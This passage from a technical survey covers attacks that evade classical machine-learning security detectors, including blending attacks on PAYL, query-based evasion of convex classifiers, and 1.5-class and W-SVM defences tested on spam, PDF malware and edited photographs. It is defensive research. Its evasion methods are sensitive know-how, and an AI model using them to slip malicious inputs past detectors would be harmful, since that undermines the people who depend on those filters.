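Fogla and colleagues suggested a detector that would make the attacker imitate several models at once. Perdisci and Lee, who had both worked on the attack, built one with Gu. It consists of 11 one-class SVMs, each of which looks at pairs of bytes separated by a fixed number of other bytes, from 0 to 10. Each gap gives 65,536 pair frequencies, which a clustering algorithm combines into far fewer totals, 40 in the version with the best results. The SVMs use an RBF kernel with $\gamma=0.5$, and the ensemble accepts a payload if at least six of them do.

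Perdisci and colleagues trained the detectors on one day of web requests, about 384,000 packets, and measured false positives on the next four days, about 1.3 million packets. They used 18 attacks totaling 126 packets, including a three-packet blending attack built to evade two-byte PAYL. They counted an attack as detected if the system flagged at least one of its packets.

| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks detected (of 18) | Attack packets flagged |
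|---|---|---|---|
| Single-byte PAYL | 0.15% | 17 | 69.1% |
| Single-byte PAYL | 5.70% | 18 | 73.8% |
| Two-byte PAYL | 0.13% | 17 | 96.0% |
| Two-byte PAYL | 11.26% | 17 | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of SVMs | 0.004% | 17 | 68.5% |
| Ensemble of SVMs | 0.49% | 18 | 99.2% |

Whenever a detector caught 17 of the 18 attacks, it missed the blending attack. The ensemble caught the blending attack at a false positive rate of 0.49%, which is about 1,600 false alarms a day on one department's traffic. Single-byte PAYL needed a false positive rate of at least 4.02% to catch it.

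This is a clear improvement on PAYL, but it is weak evidence that the ensemble is hard to evade. The blending attack was designed for a different detector, so it was only a transferred attack against the ensemble. A single model also did better on the same test. It applied PAYL's distance to adjacent pairs clustered into 10 totals, and it caught all 18 attacks at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Perdisci and colleagues still preferred the ensemble because they thought an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to any single model. That is plausible, but they didn't test an adapted attack on either system.

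They argue that to evade the ensemble, an attacker would have to imitate the frequencies of seven-byte sequences. This would also match the frequencies of every pair with a gap of 0 to 5 and so evade six of the 11 SVMs, enough to win the vote. That would be sufficient, but the attacker only has to bring 240 numbers close enough to normal, because each of the six SVMs uses 40 totals. This is probably still much harder than evading PAYL, though a lot easier than matching all $256^7$ possible sequences. Ariu and Giacinto (2009), in *McPAD*, later reported that against more advanced blending attacks, a one-class ensemble's detection rate at a low false positive rate stayed relatively high only "in some cases".

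### Finding a cheap evasion from yes-or-no answers

The blending attacker knew the detection algorithm. An attacker who knows less can submit inputs and observe whether the detector accepts them. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues proved in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that, for some detectors, this is enough to find an evasion that changes the intended attack almost as little as possible. Their theorem covers any classifier whose accepted or refused set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

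The cost of changing the malicious input $x^0$ into $x$ is a weighted sum of the changes to its $D$ features:

$$A(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}c_d\,|x_d-x^0_d|$$

The positive weights $c_d$ measure how much the attacker minds changing each feature. A spammer, for example, would put a high weight on removing the link to the shop. The attacker looks for an accepted input whose cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the lowest possible. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the features, can query any point in the feature space, and has one accepted input to start from. It also assumes that the detector is deterministic and stays fixed during the attack. Finally, $x^0$ must lie strictly inside the refused set, because otherwise some accepted inputs would have a cost close to zero.

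The simpler case is a convex refused set. All the points that cost at most $C$ form a diamond-shaped body around $x^0$ with $2D$ corners, and at each corner only one feature differs from $x^0$. The attacker queries the corners. If the detector refuses all of them, convexity means that it refuses everything between them, so no evasion costs $C$ or less. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion at that cost. Either answer narrows the range for the lowest cost. If the range starts at $C^+$ to $C^-$, the number of rounds required is

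$$L=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\epsilon)}\right\rceil$$

With the 135 features of the re-implemented PDFrate, a starting range of 1 to 1,000 and $\epsilon=0.1$, this takes seven rounds and at most 1,890 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a variant that needs fewer queries, on the order of $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$.

One-class models more often have a convex accepted set, and then checking the corners of the diamond isn't enough, because the accepted set can touch the diamond anywhere on its surface. Nelson and colleagues instead use an algorithm that takes a random walk through the accepted set, using queries to stay inside, and averages the points it visits to estimate the centre. It then cuts the set through the centre and keeps the side that could contain lower-cost points. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. The algorithm stops when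 it finds a point with cost at most $C$, or when the remaining volume is so small that such a point almost certainly doesn't exist. The attacker then repeats the search with a different $C$.

The number of queries grows as $D^5$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 135 features, $D^5$ is about 45 billion, so the theorem's attack is impractical at that size. But the growth is polynomial, so the theorem does show that a convex acceptance region doesn't force the attacker to make exponentially many queries. An attacker who doesn't need a near-optimal evasion can use far fewer. For example, a binary search along the line from the known accepted input to $x^0$ usually takes a dozen or so queries to find the point where the detector starts rejecting inputs.

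The same method works for the Euclidean length of the change, and for many other convex costs, when the accepted set is convex. If the refused set is convex instead, using Euclidean length as the cost requires exponentially many queries in the worst case. For 135 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, the lower bound is above $10^{50}$.

Several one-class models meet the convexity condition. Nelson and colleagues list detectors that accept inputs within a hypersphere, some detectors based on principal component analysis (which measures how far an input lies from a flat subspace fitted to the data), and detectors that threshold a log-concave density such as the normal distribution. PAYL's distance is a sum of absolute values, so for a given packet length and a single profile, the set of byte frequencies it accepts is convex. A linear autoencoder also accepts a convex set, because its reconstruction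 error is a convex function of the input. The theorem still applies if a detector requires two such models to accept an input, since the overlap of two convex sets is convex.

The theorem doesn't generally cover a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, because the set of inputs it accepts may not be convex. If the training data form two separate clusters and the kernel is narrow, the model accepts two regions with rejected inputs between them. A majority vote, as in the ensemble of Perdisci and colleagues, can also produce a set that isn't convex. Nelson and colleagues leave SVMs as an open problem. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can evade these detectors through queries, but this isn't evidence that they resist such attacks.

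Real attackers face other obstacles. They usually have to submit an actual email or file, and it can be hard to construct one with a given list of feature values. They may also know only some of the features or get unreliable answers. But the operator can't stop this attack by hiding the scores, which might have stopped the search that defeated Hidost.

### Attacks that get past a one-class model

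A detector that makes evasion harder could still leave its operator worse off once an attacker succeeds. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with $N$ yes-or-no features. The legitimate example has all of them and the malicious example has none. A classifier that checks one feature accepts half of all random probes, while a one-class model that requires all $N$ accepts only one in $2^N$, or one in 1,024 for ten features. But the only probe the one-class model accepts is identical to the legitimate example, so the defender can't retrain on the same features to separate the two.

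Sethi and colleagues tested the idea by comparing a one-class SVM, trained on the legitimate data, with a two-class SVM on three datasets. Two datasets were synthetic, and the third, from a CAPTCHA study, contained 26 features of mouse movements by people and bots. The attacker sees only whether the model accepts each probe, and uses the accepted probes to generate more attack inputs.

Besides the attack success rate, they report two other measures. Data leakage is the share of attack inputs that a separate one-class SVM, trained on the legitimate data, classifies as legitimate. Adversarial margin density is the share of successful attacks on which 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features, disagree enough that neither class gets more than 75% of the votes. A high density is good for the defender because many successful attacks then look odd on at least some features.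 The last column of the table is the success rate multiplied by one minus this density, which roughly estimates the share of attacks that get through without looking odd.

| Data | Model | Attack success rate | Data leakage | Margin density | Successful and outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | One-class | 56% | 0.67 | 0 | 56% |
| Synthetic, 2 features | Two-class | 89% | 0 | 0.85 | 13% |
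| Synthetic, 10 features | One-class | 4% | 0.67 | 0 | 4% |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Two-class | 99% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 71% |
| Mouse movements | One-class | 88% | 0.23 | 0 | 88% |
| Mouse movements | Two-class | 99% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 85% |

The one-class model was harder to evade on all three datasets, and none of the attacks that got past it fell in the margin. Sethi and colleagues conclude that restrictive models are a poor long-term choice. In the last column, however, the one-class model is far worse with two features, far better with ten, and about the same on the mouse data.

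The leakage figures are hard to interpret. The SVM that measures leakage has the same settings as the one-class defender used to illustrate the attack. If the two also share training data, nearly every attack that the defender accepts should count as leakage. On the mouse data, however, 88% of attacks succeeded but the leakage was only 0.23.

The choice of data also favours one-class models in one respect. Sethi and colleagues left three other datasets, one of phishing websites and two of handwritten digits, out of this comparison because one-class SVMs were too inaccurate on them. Their attacker also succeeds with any input that the model accepts, whereas a real attacker needs one that still does harm. The blending attack shows that a harmful input can sometimes have nearly normal features, but this won't be possible for every kind of attack.

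A more careful attacker removes much of the two-class model's advantage. In another experiment, the attacker probed an ensemble of two-class SVMs, trained its own models on the results, and kept only the probes that these models confidently classed as legitimate. The margin density fell from 0.19 to 0.002 on the mouse data and from 0.62 to 0.19 on the phishing data, and the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

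As a remedy, Sethi and colleagues trained the deployed classifier on only half of the features, so that probing it revealed nothing about the importance of the others. Attacks still succeeded about 99% of the time. But the change raised the margin density on the phishing data from 0.19 to 0.56, while lowering accuracy by about four percentage points. On the mouse data the density rose only to 0.075, so most attacks there would still have been hard to notice.

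### Relevance to neural networks

None of these experiments involved a neural network. The blending attack is probably the most relevant to neural networks, because a designer can train a one-class model on a network's internal features in the same way as on byte frequencies. The acceptance region is closed in the feature space, but very different inputs may still produce features inside it. An attacker may not be able to find such inputs. Fogla and colleagues' attacker could rewrite and pad a packet freely, while attacks on images usually have to keep the change small. However, an attacker with perfect knowledge of a network can use its gradients to move the features in a chosen direction.

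The convex query theorem applies less well here. It requires the accepted or refused set to be convex in the space where the attacker submits queries and the size of changes is measured. A sphere in a network's feature space generally corresponds to a complicated, non-convex set of images, and the attacker can submit images but not arbitrary feature values. Even for a detector that accepts a convex set of images, the bound would be of little use, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and $3{,}072^5$ is about $3\times10^{17}$.

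## How the combined detectors are built

Perdisci and colleagues' ensemble used only one-class models, so it did not learn from attacks the defender had already collected. Biggio and colleagues' 1.5-class detector keeps the one-class models and adds a two-class classifier trained on those attacks.

### The 1.5-class detector

Three models score the feature vector $x$ in parallel:

- A two-class classifier, trained on legitimate and malicious samples, gives a score $g_1(x)$ that is positive on the malicious side of its boundary.
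- A one-class classifier, trained on legitimate samples, gives a score $g_2(x)$ that is higher for inputs that resemble them.
- A second one-class classifier, trained on malicious samples, gives a score $g_3(x)$ that is higher for inputs that resemble those.

The combiner is a fourth model, and its only input is the list of three scores, $z(x)=(g_1(x),g_2(x),g_3(x))$. It is also a one-class classifier. Biggio and colleagues train it on the scores of legitimate samples, so it accepts inputs whose three scores look like those of a legitimate sample.

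| Input | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legitimate sample | Negative | High | Low |
| Familiar kind of attack | Positive | Low | High |
| Attack moved just across the two-class boundary | Slightly negative | Low | Fairly high |
| Attack moved into an unpopulated region | Negative | Low | Low |

The two-class classifier alone would accept both altered attacks. An attack in an unpopulated region may differ from a legitimate sample only in its $g_2$ score, so the combiner must be sensitive to that score to detect the attack.

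Biggio and colleagues used a linear SVM as the two-class model for spam and an RBF SVM for PDF malware. The other three models were one-class SVMs with RBF kernels. The combiner's score is therefore

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z(x)-z(x_i)\rVert^2\right)-\rho$$

where the $x_i$ are legitimate samples, and the detector accepts $x$ if $f(x)\ge 0$. (Biggio and colleagues use the convention that higher scores mean malicious. Reversing the sign of a component score makes no difference to the combiner, because the distances between score vectors stay the same.)

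Under this formula, an input is suspicious if its scores are unusual in any direction, even if the two-class model rates it as more legitimate than every training sample. An attacker who pushes $g_1$ as low as possible can therefore overshoot the range of legitimate scores. The scores also need comparable scales. If $g_1$ varies by 10 units among legitimate samples and $g_2$ by only 0.1, the distance depends almost entirely on $g_1$, and the combiner can barely detect the attacks that $g_2$ should expose.

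### The gradient of the whole system

An attacker with perfect knowledge can differentiate through all four models at once. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(x)=-2\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert z(x)-z(x_i)\rVert^2}\,\bigl(z(x)-z(x_i)\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

With the minus sign, each term in the sum points from the input's current scores towards those of one legitimate sample, and the kernel gives more weight to samples with similar scores. This is the direction in which the attacker wants the three scores to move. The matrix $\partial z/\partial x$ translates it into changes to the features. It has three rows, one for the gradient of each component score, and as many columns as there are features. For a linear SVM the row is just the list of feature weights. For an RBF model it is

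$$\nabla g_j(x)=-2\gamma_j\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_{j,i}\,K_j(x_i,x)\,(x-x_i)$$

with every $y_i$ equal to 1 in a one-class model. The attacker takes small steps that raise $f$ and stays within the permitted distance of the original, as in the attack on a single classifier.

This gradient can mislead an evaluator because the RBF rows contain the kernel and so shrink with distance. In an unpopulated region, the gradient gives an attack almost no information about how to raise $g_2$, so the attack can stall even if an accepted input is within reach. Biggio and colleagues therefore run the attack from several starting points and keep the best result. When features can take only certain values, such as whether a word is present, their attack uses the gradient to pick the most promising features, tries changing each separately and keeps the best change.

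### Training choices

In *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) report that the one-class components are the hard part to train. They built 1.5-class detectors to tell unedited photographs from ones that had been resized, smoothed with a median filter or given more contrast, with a separate detector for each kind of edit. The features are 686 numbers that describe how differences between neighbouring pixels occur together. The four models in each detector are SVMs with RBF kernels.

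Barni and colleagues divided 7,997 photographs into separate sets and made edited copies of each photograph. They used 5,000 to train the three components and 1,000 to choose their settings. They used the remaining 1,997 for the combiner, with 300 to choose its settings, 700 to train it and 997 to test it. The combiner needs far fewer photographs because it has only three inputs.

Training the combiner on separate data probably matters because a model's scores on its own training samples are unrepresentative. In a one-class RBF model, each support vector's score includes a contribution from its kernel value with itself, which is 1, the maximum, while a new photograph gets no such contribution. A combiner trained on those scores would be fitted to higher values of $g_2$ than new legitimate photographs usually get, and would reject too many of them.

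The second choice concerns errors during validation, when the designers compare candidate settings. Barni and colleagues minimise

$$\alpha P_{fa}+\beta P_{md}$$

where $P_{fa}$ is the share of unedited photographs that the model flags and $P_{md}$ is the share of edited ones that it misses. The two-class model has equal weights. The two one-class components have $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.8$, and the combiner has 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose one candidate flags 2% of unedited photographs and misses 10% of edited ones, while another flags 12% and misses 3%. Equal weights favour the first (6% against 7.5%), but weights of 0.2 and 0.8 favour the second (4.8% against 8.4%).

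This is meant to shrink the acceptance region of the models trained on unedited photographs and enlarge that of the model trained on edited ones. An attacker then has to move an image further to get it into the first region or out of the second. Barni and colleagues accept that this makes the one-class models less accurate when there is no attack, and they rely on the two-class model to compensate.

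This procedure also makes gamma easier to choose than for a one-class model alone, because the designer has malicious samples for validation even when training leaves them out. Biggio and colleagues similarly chose every SVM's settings by cross-validation to minimise classification error. However, $P_{md}$ measures misses among ordinary edited photographs, not attacked ones, so the weights are only an indirect way to improve security.

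The weights may have had little effect on the combiner. In all three tasks, the search chose $\nu=\gamma=2^{-10}$, the smallest values that Barni and colleagues tried. With $\nu$ this low, the combiner can't reject any of its 700 training photographs, since $700\times2^{-10}$ is about 0.7. A weight of 0.9 on misses would normally favour a stricter model, but the scores of edited photographs were probably so far from the others that even a loose region excluded them.

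### Is the whole acceptance region closed?

Biggio et al. and Barni et al. both describe the 1.5-class detector as enclosing the legitimate data. Neither group derives a condition for this, and the formulas don't guarantee it. The combiner accepts a closed region of score vectors, but an unlimited number of distant inputs can have nearly the same scores.

The starting point is a theorem about a single model. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that the region an RBF SVM assigns to its positive class is bounded if and only if the constant $b$ is negative, since the score tends to $b$ far from the data. The same reasoning applies to each component of a 1.5-class detector. If all three use RBF kernels, the scores of a distant input tend to

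$$z_\infty=(b_1,\,-\rho_2,\,-\rho_3)$$

where $b_1$ is the two-class model's constant and $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the offsets of the one-class models. The combiner's score therefore tends to

$$f_\infty=\sum_i\alpha_i\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert z_\infty-z(x_i)\rVert^2\right)-\rho$$

Beyond some distance, the detector rejects everything if $f_\infty$ is negative, so the acceptance region is closed, and accepts everything if $f_\infty$ is positive. A designer can compute $f_\infty$ as soon as training ends.

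It is probably negative, because legitimate samples usually have a positive $g_2$ and distant inputs have a $g_2$ of $-\rho_2$. But it may not be, because the combiner is partly meant to accept legitimate samples that the one-class model would reject, and these can have a $g_2$ close to $-\rho_2$.

A small example shows how this can open the region. Suppose that legitimate and malicious samples are so far apart that $g_3$ is about $-\rho_3$ for every legitimate sample, as it is for distant inputs, so only $g_1$ and $g_2$ matter. Suppose also that the combiner, like those of Barni and colleagues, has a very wide kernel and can't reject any training sample. For small $u$, $e^{-u}$ is about $1-u$, so if the scores vary by only a few units, the combiner accepts roughly the smallest circle that contains all its training scores.

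Suppose the training scores $(g_1,g_2)$ lie in the rectangle $[-1.5,-0.5]\times[-0.1,0.3]$, with a sample at each corner. The smallest circle enclosing them has its centre at $(-1,0.1)$ and a radius of 0.54. If $b_1=-0.6$ and $\rho_2=0.6$, distant inputs end up at $(-0.6,-0.6)$, which is 0.81 from the centre, so the detector rejects them. Adding one unusual legitimate sample at $(-0.5,-0.55)$ moves the centre to $(-1,-0.125)$ and increases the radius to 0.66. Distant inputs are then 0.62 from the centre, so the detector accepts all of them.

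A slightly higher nu would let the combiner leave out the unusual sample, but would cause a false positive. A different $b_1$ would also help. With $b_1=0.6$, distant inputs would be 1.67 from the centre of the larger circle, well outside it. But there is no strong reason to expect $b_1$ to have a favourable sign. When Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained SVMs to separate one class from another, only about half had a negative constant. The constant was usually negative when they trained one class against all the others, probably because the other classes surrounded that class. For the same reason, a more varied collection of malicious samples may help close the legitimate region.

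They also propose training the SVM to have a negative constant by adding $\lambda b$ to the quantity that training minimises and discarding any settings that still give the wrong sign. The designer of a 1.5-class detector could similarly discard settings for which $f_\infty$ is not negative.

If the features have no upper limit, a linear two-class model, like the one in Biggio and colleagues' spam filter, makes the condition stricter. The detector is then closed only if it rejects distant inputs for every value of $g_1$, not just at $b_1$. Moving in most directions sends $g_1$ towards plus or minus infinity, where the combiner rejects the input, but an attacker can move parallel to the boundary and keep $g_1$ at any chosen value while $g_2$ and $g_3$ approach $-\rho_2$ and $-\rho_3$.

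Real features are often bounded. Biggio and colleagues scaled their 114 PDF features to lie between 0 and 1, so no two files can be more than 10.7 apart. With $\gamma=1$, the kernel is close to zero well before that distance, and $f_\infty$ describes much of the space. With $\gamma=2^{-10}$, the smallest value in their search, the kernel is still 0.89 between opposite corners. In that case $f_\infty$ is of little use, and the designer has to check the detector's outputs in unpopulated regions directly.

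### A one-class gate

A simpler combination runs the two-class model only on inputs that a one-class model accepts. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) applies this to digital watermarks, which are patterns hidden in an image to show where it came from. The attacker submits altered versions of a marked image to a watermark detector, hoping to find one that looks good but no longer triggers it. Many of these queries look nothing like a normal picture, and Quiring and colleagues use the one-class model to catch them.

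To build the one-class part, they made plausible variations of the marked image by compressing it, removing noise, changing the brightness and so on. The gate then measures the average distance from a submitted image $x$ to its $k$ nearest variations:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in N_x}\lVert v-x\rVert$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of those variations, and $k$ is 3. If $d(x)$ reaches a threshold $\delta$, the image counts as implausible. Every image that passes is less than $\delta$ from at least one variation, so the gate's acceptance region is closed regardless of the two-class model.

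For implausible images, Quiring and colleagues suggest either answering at random or blocking further queries from the same source. Random answers disrupt an attacker's search for the decision boundary, and accepting a badly distorted image does little harm when the attacker wants a good-looking copy. In a malware filter, random answers would let some distant inputs through, so only outright rejection gives a closed region of accepted inputs.

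If the threshold $\delta$ is too large, the gate accepts the attacker's queries and the attack proceeds as before. If it is too small, the gate flags legitimate variations, and the attacker may start to exploit the gate's boundary instead.

The same design has uses unrelated to attackers. In *Photometric identification of blue horizontal branch stars* (2010), a one-class SVM removes objects unlike the training data before a two-class SVM classifies the rest. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggested the opposite order for spam, with the one-class model after the spam filter. For yes-or-no decisions, the order affects only the amount of computation, because either way the system accepts an input only if both models accept it.

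The gate accepts only inputs that the two-class model would also accept, so adding it can never make an attack easier. The 1.5-class combiner lacks this advantage because it can accept an input that the two-class model rejects, if $g_1$ is only slightly too high and the other scores look normal. In principle, this could make some attacks easier.

The disadvantage is that false rejections accumulate. If each model wrongly rejects 0.5% of legitimate inputs, the gate rejects up to 1%. The gate also rejects any legitimate input that fails the one-class check, however confident the two-class model is. A 1.5-class combiner can accept such an input, but the circle example shows the risk of doing so.

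### The W-SVM

A gate with one region for all the known classes ignores the differences between them. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) reports that even when each class has its own one-class model, the ability to detect new classes remains rather low. Scheirer, Jain and Boult's *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014) proposed the Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM, which gives each class both a one-class model and a two-class SVM trained to separate it from the others. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that an early application was detecting fake fingerprints, where a good fake is very close to a live finger in the feature space.

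The W-SVM starts with a check for each class $y$. If the one-class model gives a probability $P_O(y\mid x)$ above a threshold $\delta_\tau$, the indicator $\iota_y$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The two-class SVM's score then gives two more probabilities. $P_\eta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the input belongs with the class's own samples, and $P_\psi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it does not belong with the other classes. Both come from Weibull distributions, which statisticians use to model extreme values. Here they describe the scores of the training samples closest to the boundary. As Geng and colleagues write the rule, the system picks

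$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;P_\eta(y\mid x)\,P_\psi(y\mid x)\,\iota_y\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\eta(y^*\mid x)\,P_\psi(y^*\mid x)\ge\delta_R$$

and rejects the input if no class qualifies.

The usual value of $\delta_\tau$ is only 0.001, according to *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018). The one-class check thus excludes inputs with almost no support from the training data and leaves the rest to the two-class SVM. This is much looser than a normal gate, so it should cause few false positives. The second threshold, $\delta_R$, is half the "openness" of the problem, which Geng and colleagues define as

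$$O^*=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TR}|+|C_{TE}|}}$$

where $|C_{TR}|$ and $|C_{TE}|$ are the numbers of classes in training and testing. With 10 classes in training and 20 in testing, the openness is 0.18 and $\delta_R$ is 0.09.

This rule is better suited to detecting new classes than to detecting evasion. A defender rarely knows how many classes will appear, and an altered malicious file doesn't belong to a new class. If the system is trained on legitimate and malicious files and receives only those two classes, the openness and $\delta_R$ are both zero, so only the loose one-class check can reject a file.

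That check also makes the region bounded. Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that the W-SVM gets its bound from the one-class models, not the Weibull distributions. Far from the data, the two-class score tends to $b$, so $P_\eta$ and $P_\psi$ tend to fixed values, and their product may exceed $\delta_R$. The P<sub>I</sub>-SVM, a related method without the one-class check, can accept an unbounded region if $b$ falls among the scores used to fit its Weibull distribution.

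*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) compared the W-SVM with an ordinary RBF SVM on KDDCUP'99, an old collection of network connections whose test data includes attack types absent from the training data. Without rejection, the RBF SVM was slightly more accurate, at 91.1% against 90.1%. When both could reject inputs with low probabilities, both reached 91.5%. More than 95% of the test samples came from known classes, though, so overall accuracy barely reflects performance on the new ones. The W-SVM was better once accuracy on unknown classes counted for at least 7% of the total. Nobody had altered the connections to evade either model, so the comparison doesn't test how well they handle adaptive attacks.

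The W-SVM also suggests a simple fix for the 1.5-class detector: keep the combiner, but reject any input for which $g_2(x)+\rho_2$, the kernel sum of the legitimate one-class model, falls below a small positive number. This sum goes to zero far from the data, so the accepted region would always be closed. Unlike with a full gate, the combiner could still accept most of the legitimate samples that the one-class model rejects.

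### A dense layer over neural features

*Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks* (Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) presents SPRITZ-1.5C, a neural version for network traffic. It replaces the two-class SVM with a convolutional network, which applies small filters across its input. It replaces the one-class SVMs with two autoencoders, one trained on legitimate traffic and the other on malicious traffic.

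The combiner is quite different from that of Biggio and colleagues. It takes 2,752 inputs instead of three, made up of 1,728 internal features from the convolutional network and a 512-number compressed code from each of the two autoencoders. These feed a dense layer of 128 units, each connected to every input, which gives the combiner about 350,000 weights. The layer feeds two outputs, one for legitimate and one for malicious. Nowroozi and colleagues train the combiner on both classes.

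This design discards the reconstruction error, which normally exposes unfamiliar inputs and made the autoencoders one-class detectors. The dense layers receive only the code $E(x)$. For a linear encoder, adding any vector $v$ with $E(v)=0$ to $x$ leaves the code and the reconstruction unchanged, while the error can grow without limit. A nonlinear encoder is harder to analyse, but it also must lose information when it compresses a 64-by-64 input into 512 numbers. If the convolutional features also change little, the combiner can't distinguish the altered input from the original.

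The dense layers also reintroduce a closed-set decision, because they have two outputs and no option to reject. They divide the whole input space between legitimate and malicious, and their training does not require the legitimate region to be bounded. If all the layers up to the two outputs use ReLU units, the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to the combined network under the same conditions as before, and the network may become confident that inputs far from the training data are legitimate. As with images, limits on the input values can keep an attacker from reaching such inputs.

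Adding the two reconstruction errors to the combiner's inputs would restore the missing information, but it wouldn't guarantee a closed region, because ordinary two-class training could give those inputs very little weight. A separate limit on the legitimate autoencoder's error would make the detector reject badly reconstructed inputs, though an autoencoder can also reconstruct some distant inputs well.

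## Tests on spam, PDF malware, image forensics and watermarks

Biggio and colleagues tested the 1.5-class detector on spam and PDF malware. They allowed the attacker a fixed number of changes to each malicious sample and measured how many samples the detector still caught. Barni and colleagues later tested it on edited photographs. They let the attack run until it succeeded, then measured how much it had changed the image.

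### Spam

Biggio and colleagues used the first 5,000 emails of TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 messages. They described each email by the presence or absence of 500 words, chosen from more than 20,000 for how well each one separates spam from other mail. In each of five repetitions, they trained on a random half of the emails and attacked all the spam in the other half.

They measure the share of malicious samples caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 1%. For example, a filter that catches 60% of spam at false positive rates below 0.5%, and all of it between 0.5% and 1%, would score 80%.

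A spammer can add words to an email or remove them by misspelling, such as writing "che4p" for "cheap". Each edit flips one feature, so the limit on an attack is the number of words changed. The attacker with perfect knowledge followed the gradient of the filter's real score. For the 1.5-class detector, this gradient ran through all four models. The attacker with limited knowledge trained a substitute on 500 emails labelled by the real filter, a fifth as many as were used to train the filter itself.

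Without an attack, the two-class SVM and the 1.5-class detector had similar, very high scores. The one-class SVMs scored very low, whether trained on legitimate mail or spam. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the low false positive rate and the large number of features.

With yes-or-no features, the squared distance between two emails is the number of words that occur in only one of them. If each email contains 40 of the 500 words, a legitimate email that shares 10 words with the nearest training email has a squared distance of 60 from it, and a spam message that shares 5 has a squared distance of 70. Legitimate emails on unusual subjects will share fewer than 10 words, so a threshold loose enough to accept 99% of legitimate mail also accepts a lot of spam.

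Against both attackers, the two-class SVM's score dropped sharply as the number of changed words rose. The 1.5-class detector's score fell more slowly. No detector could prevent a decline in this setting, because a spammer who can both add and remove words can, with enough changes, give any message the features of a legitimate email.

The improvement is a little surprising because the two added models are so inaccurate. Perhaps they are bad at recognising ordinary spam but respond to the odd combinations of words that an attack produces. The experiment compares only whole classifiers, so it doesn't show how much each component contributed.

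### PDF malware

The second dataset had 2,000 PDF files, each described by how often 114 keywords occur in it. Biggio and colleagues capped the counts at 100 and divided them by 100. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them.

The one-class SVMs did somewhat better on PDF malware than on spam. They caught more malware than the two-class SVM once the attacker could add enough keywords. The 1.5-class detector did much better than either under attack, and only slightly worse than the two-class SVM when there was no attack. Its score declined more slowly than it had on spam.

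The add-only rule probably explains much of this. Suppose a keyword occurs 40 times in a malicious file and almost never in legitimate ones. On the scale from 0 to 1, that feature can't fall below 0.4, so the file's squared distance from any legitimate file is at least about 0.16, whatever else the attacker adds. With $\gamma=16$, no kernel term in the legitimate one-class model can exceed 0.08. As in the geometric example with increase-only features, the attacker can't move the file close to the legitimate data.

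A two-class SVM offers no such protection, because the added keywords can take the file into an unpopulated region on the legitimate side.

But the one-class model's protection depends on its kernel. With $\gamma=1$, the same keyword allows kernel terms as high as 0.85, so the model hardly restricts the attacker.

These attacks were adaptive because they followed the gradient of the whole detector, but they may have been too weak. The earlier PDF attacks had included a term that drew them towards known legitimate files. Biggio and colleagues left it out because they expected several starting points to have much the same effect. If that was too optimistic, the results probably overstate the robustness of the 1.5-class detector, because its gradient can vanish far from the data, unlike that of the linear SVM it was compared with on spam.

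The attack edits lists of features instead of real emails and files, so the tests may overstate the attacker's strength. Each PDF test set held only 1,000 files, so a false positive rate of 1% is at most ten files.

### Edited photographs

Barni and colleagues considered a different kind of attacker, someone who has edited a photograph and wants it to pass as unedited. They enlarged photographs by a factor of 1.3, smoothed them with a 3-by-3-pixel median filter, or increased the local contrast. The 7,997 photographs came from RAISE, a public collection of uncompressed camera images, and measured 1,072 by 770 pixels after cropping or subsampling. For each kind of edit, they attacked 100 edited photographs from the test set.

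Without an attack, the 1.5-class detector was almost as good as the two-class SVM, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random edited photograph as more suspicious than a random unedited one. In all three tasks, the two-class SVM had an AUC of 1 and the 1.5-class detector had 0.99. The one-class components ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

The researchers also tested the resizing detectors on images altered by ordinary processing not meant to evade detection. After JPEG compression at quality 85, the two-class SVM was right 90% of the time, the 1.5-class detector 88%, and the one-class model of unedited photographs 71%. With added noise, the 1.5-class detector was more accurate than the two-class SVM at all four levels tested, with 93% accuracy compared with 87% at the weakest level and 83% compared with 74% at the strongest.

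The features are based on counts that change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient for the attack to follow. Instead, the attack changes one pixel by one grey level, records how much the detector's score changes, and undoes the change. After doing this for every pixel, which takes about 825,000 score calculations per round, it alters the most useful pixels. If altering a set fraction of them isn't enough, it starts another round. Barni and colleagues describe their attacker as having perfect knowledge, but this method needs only the features and the score.

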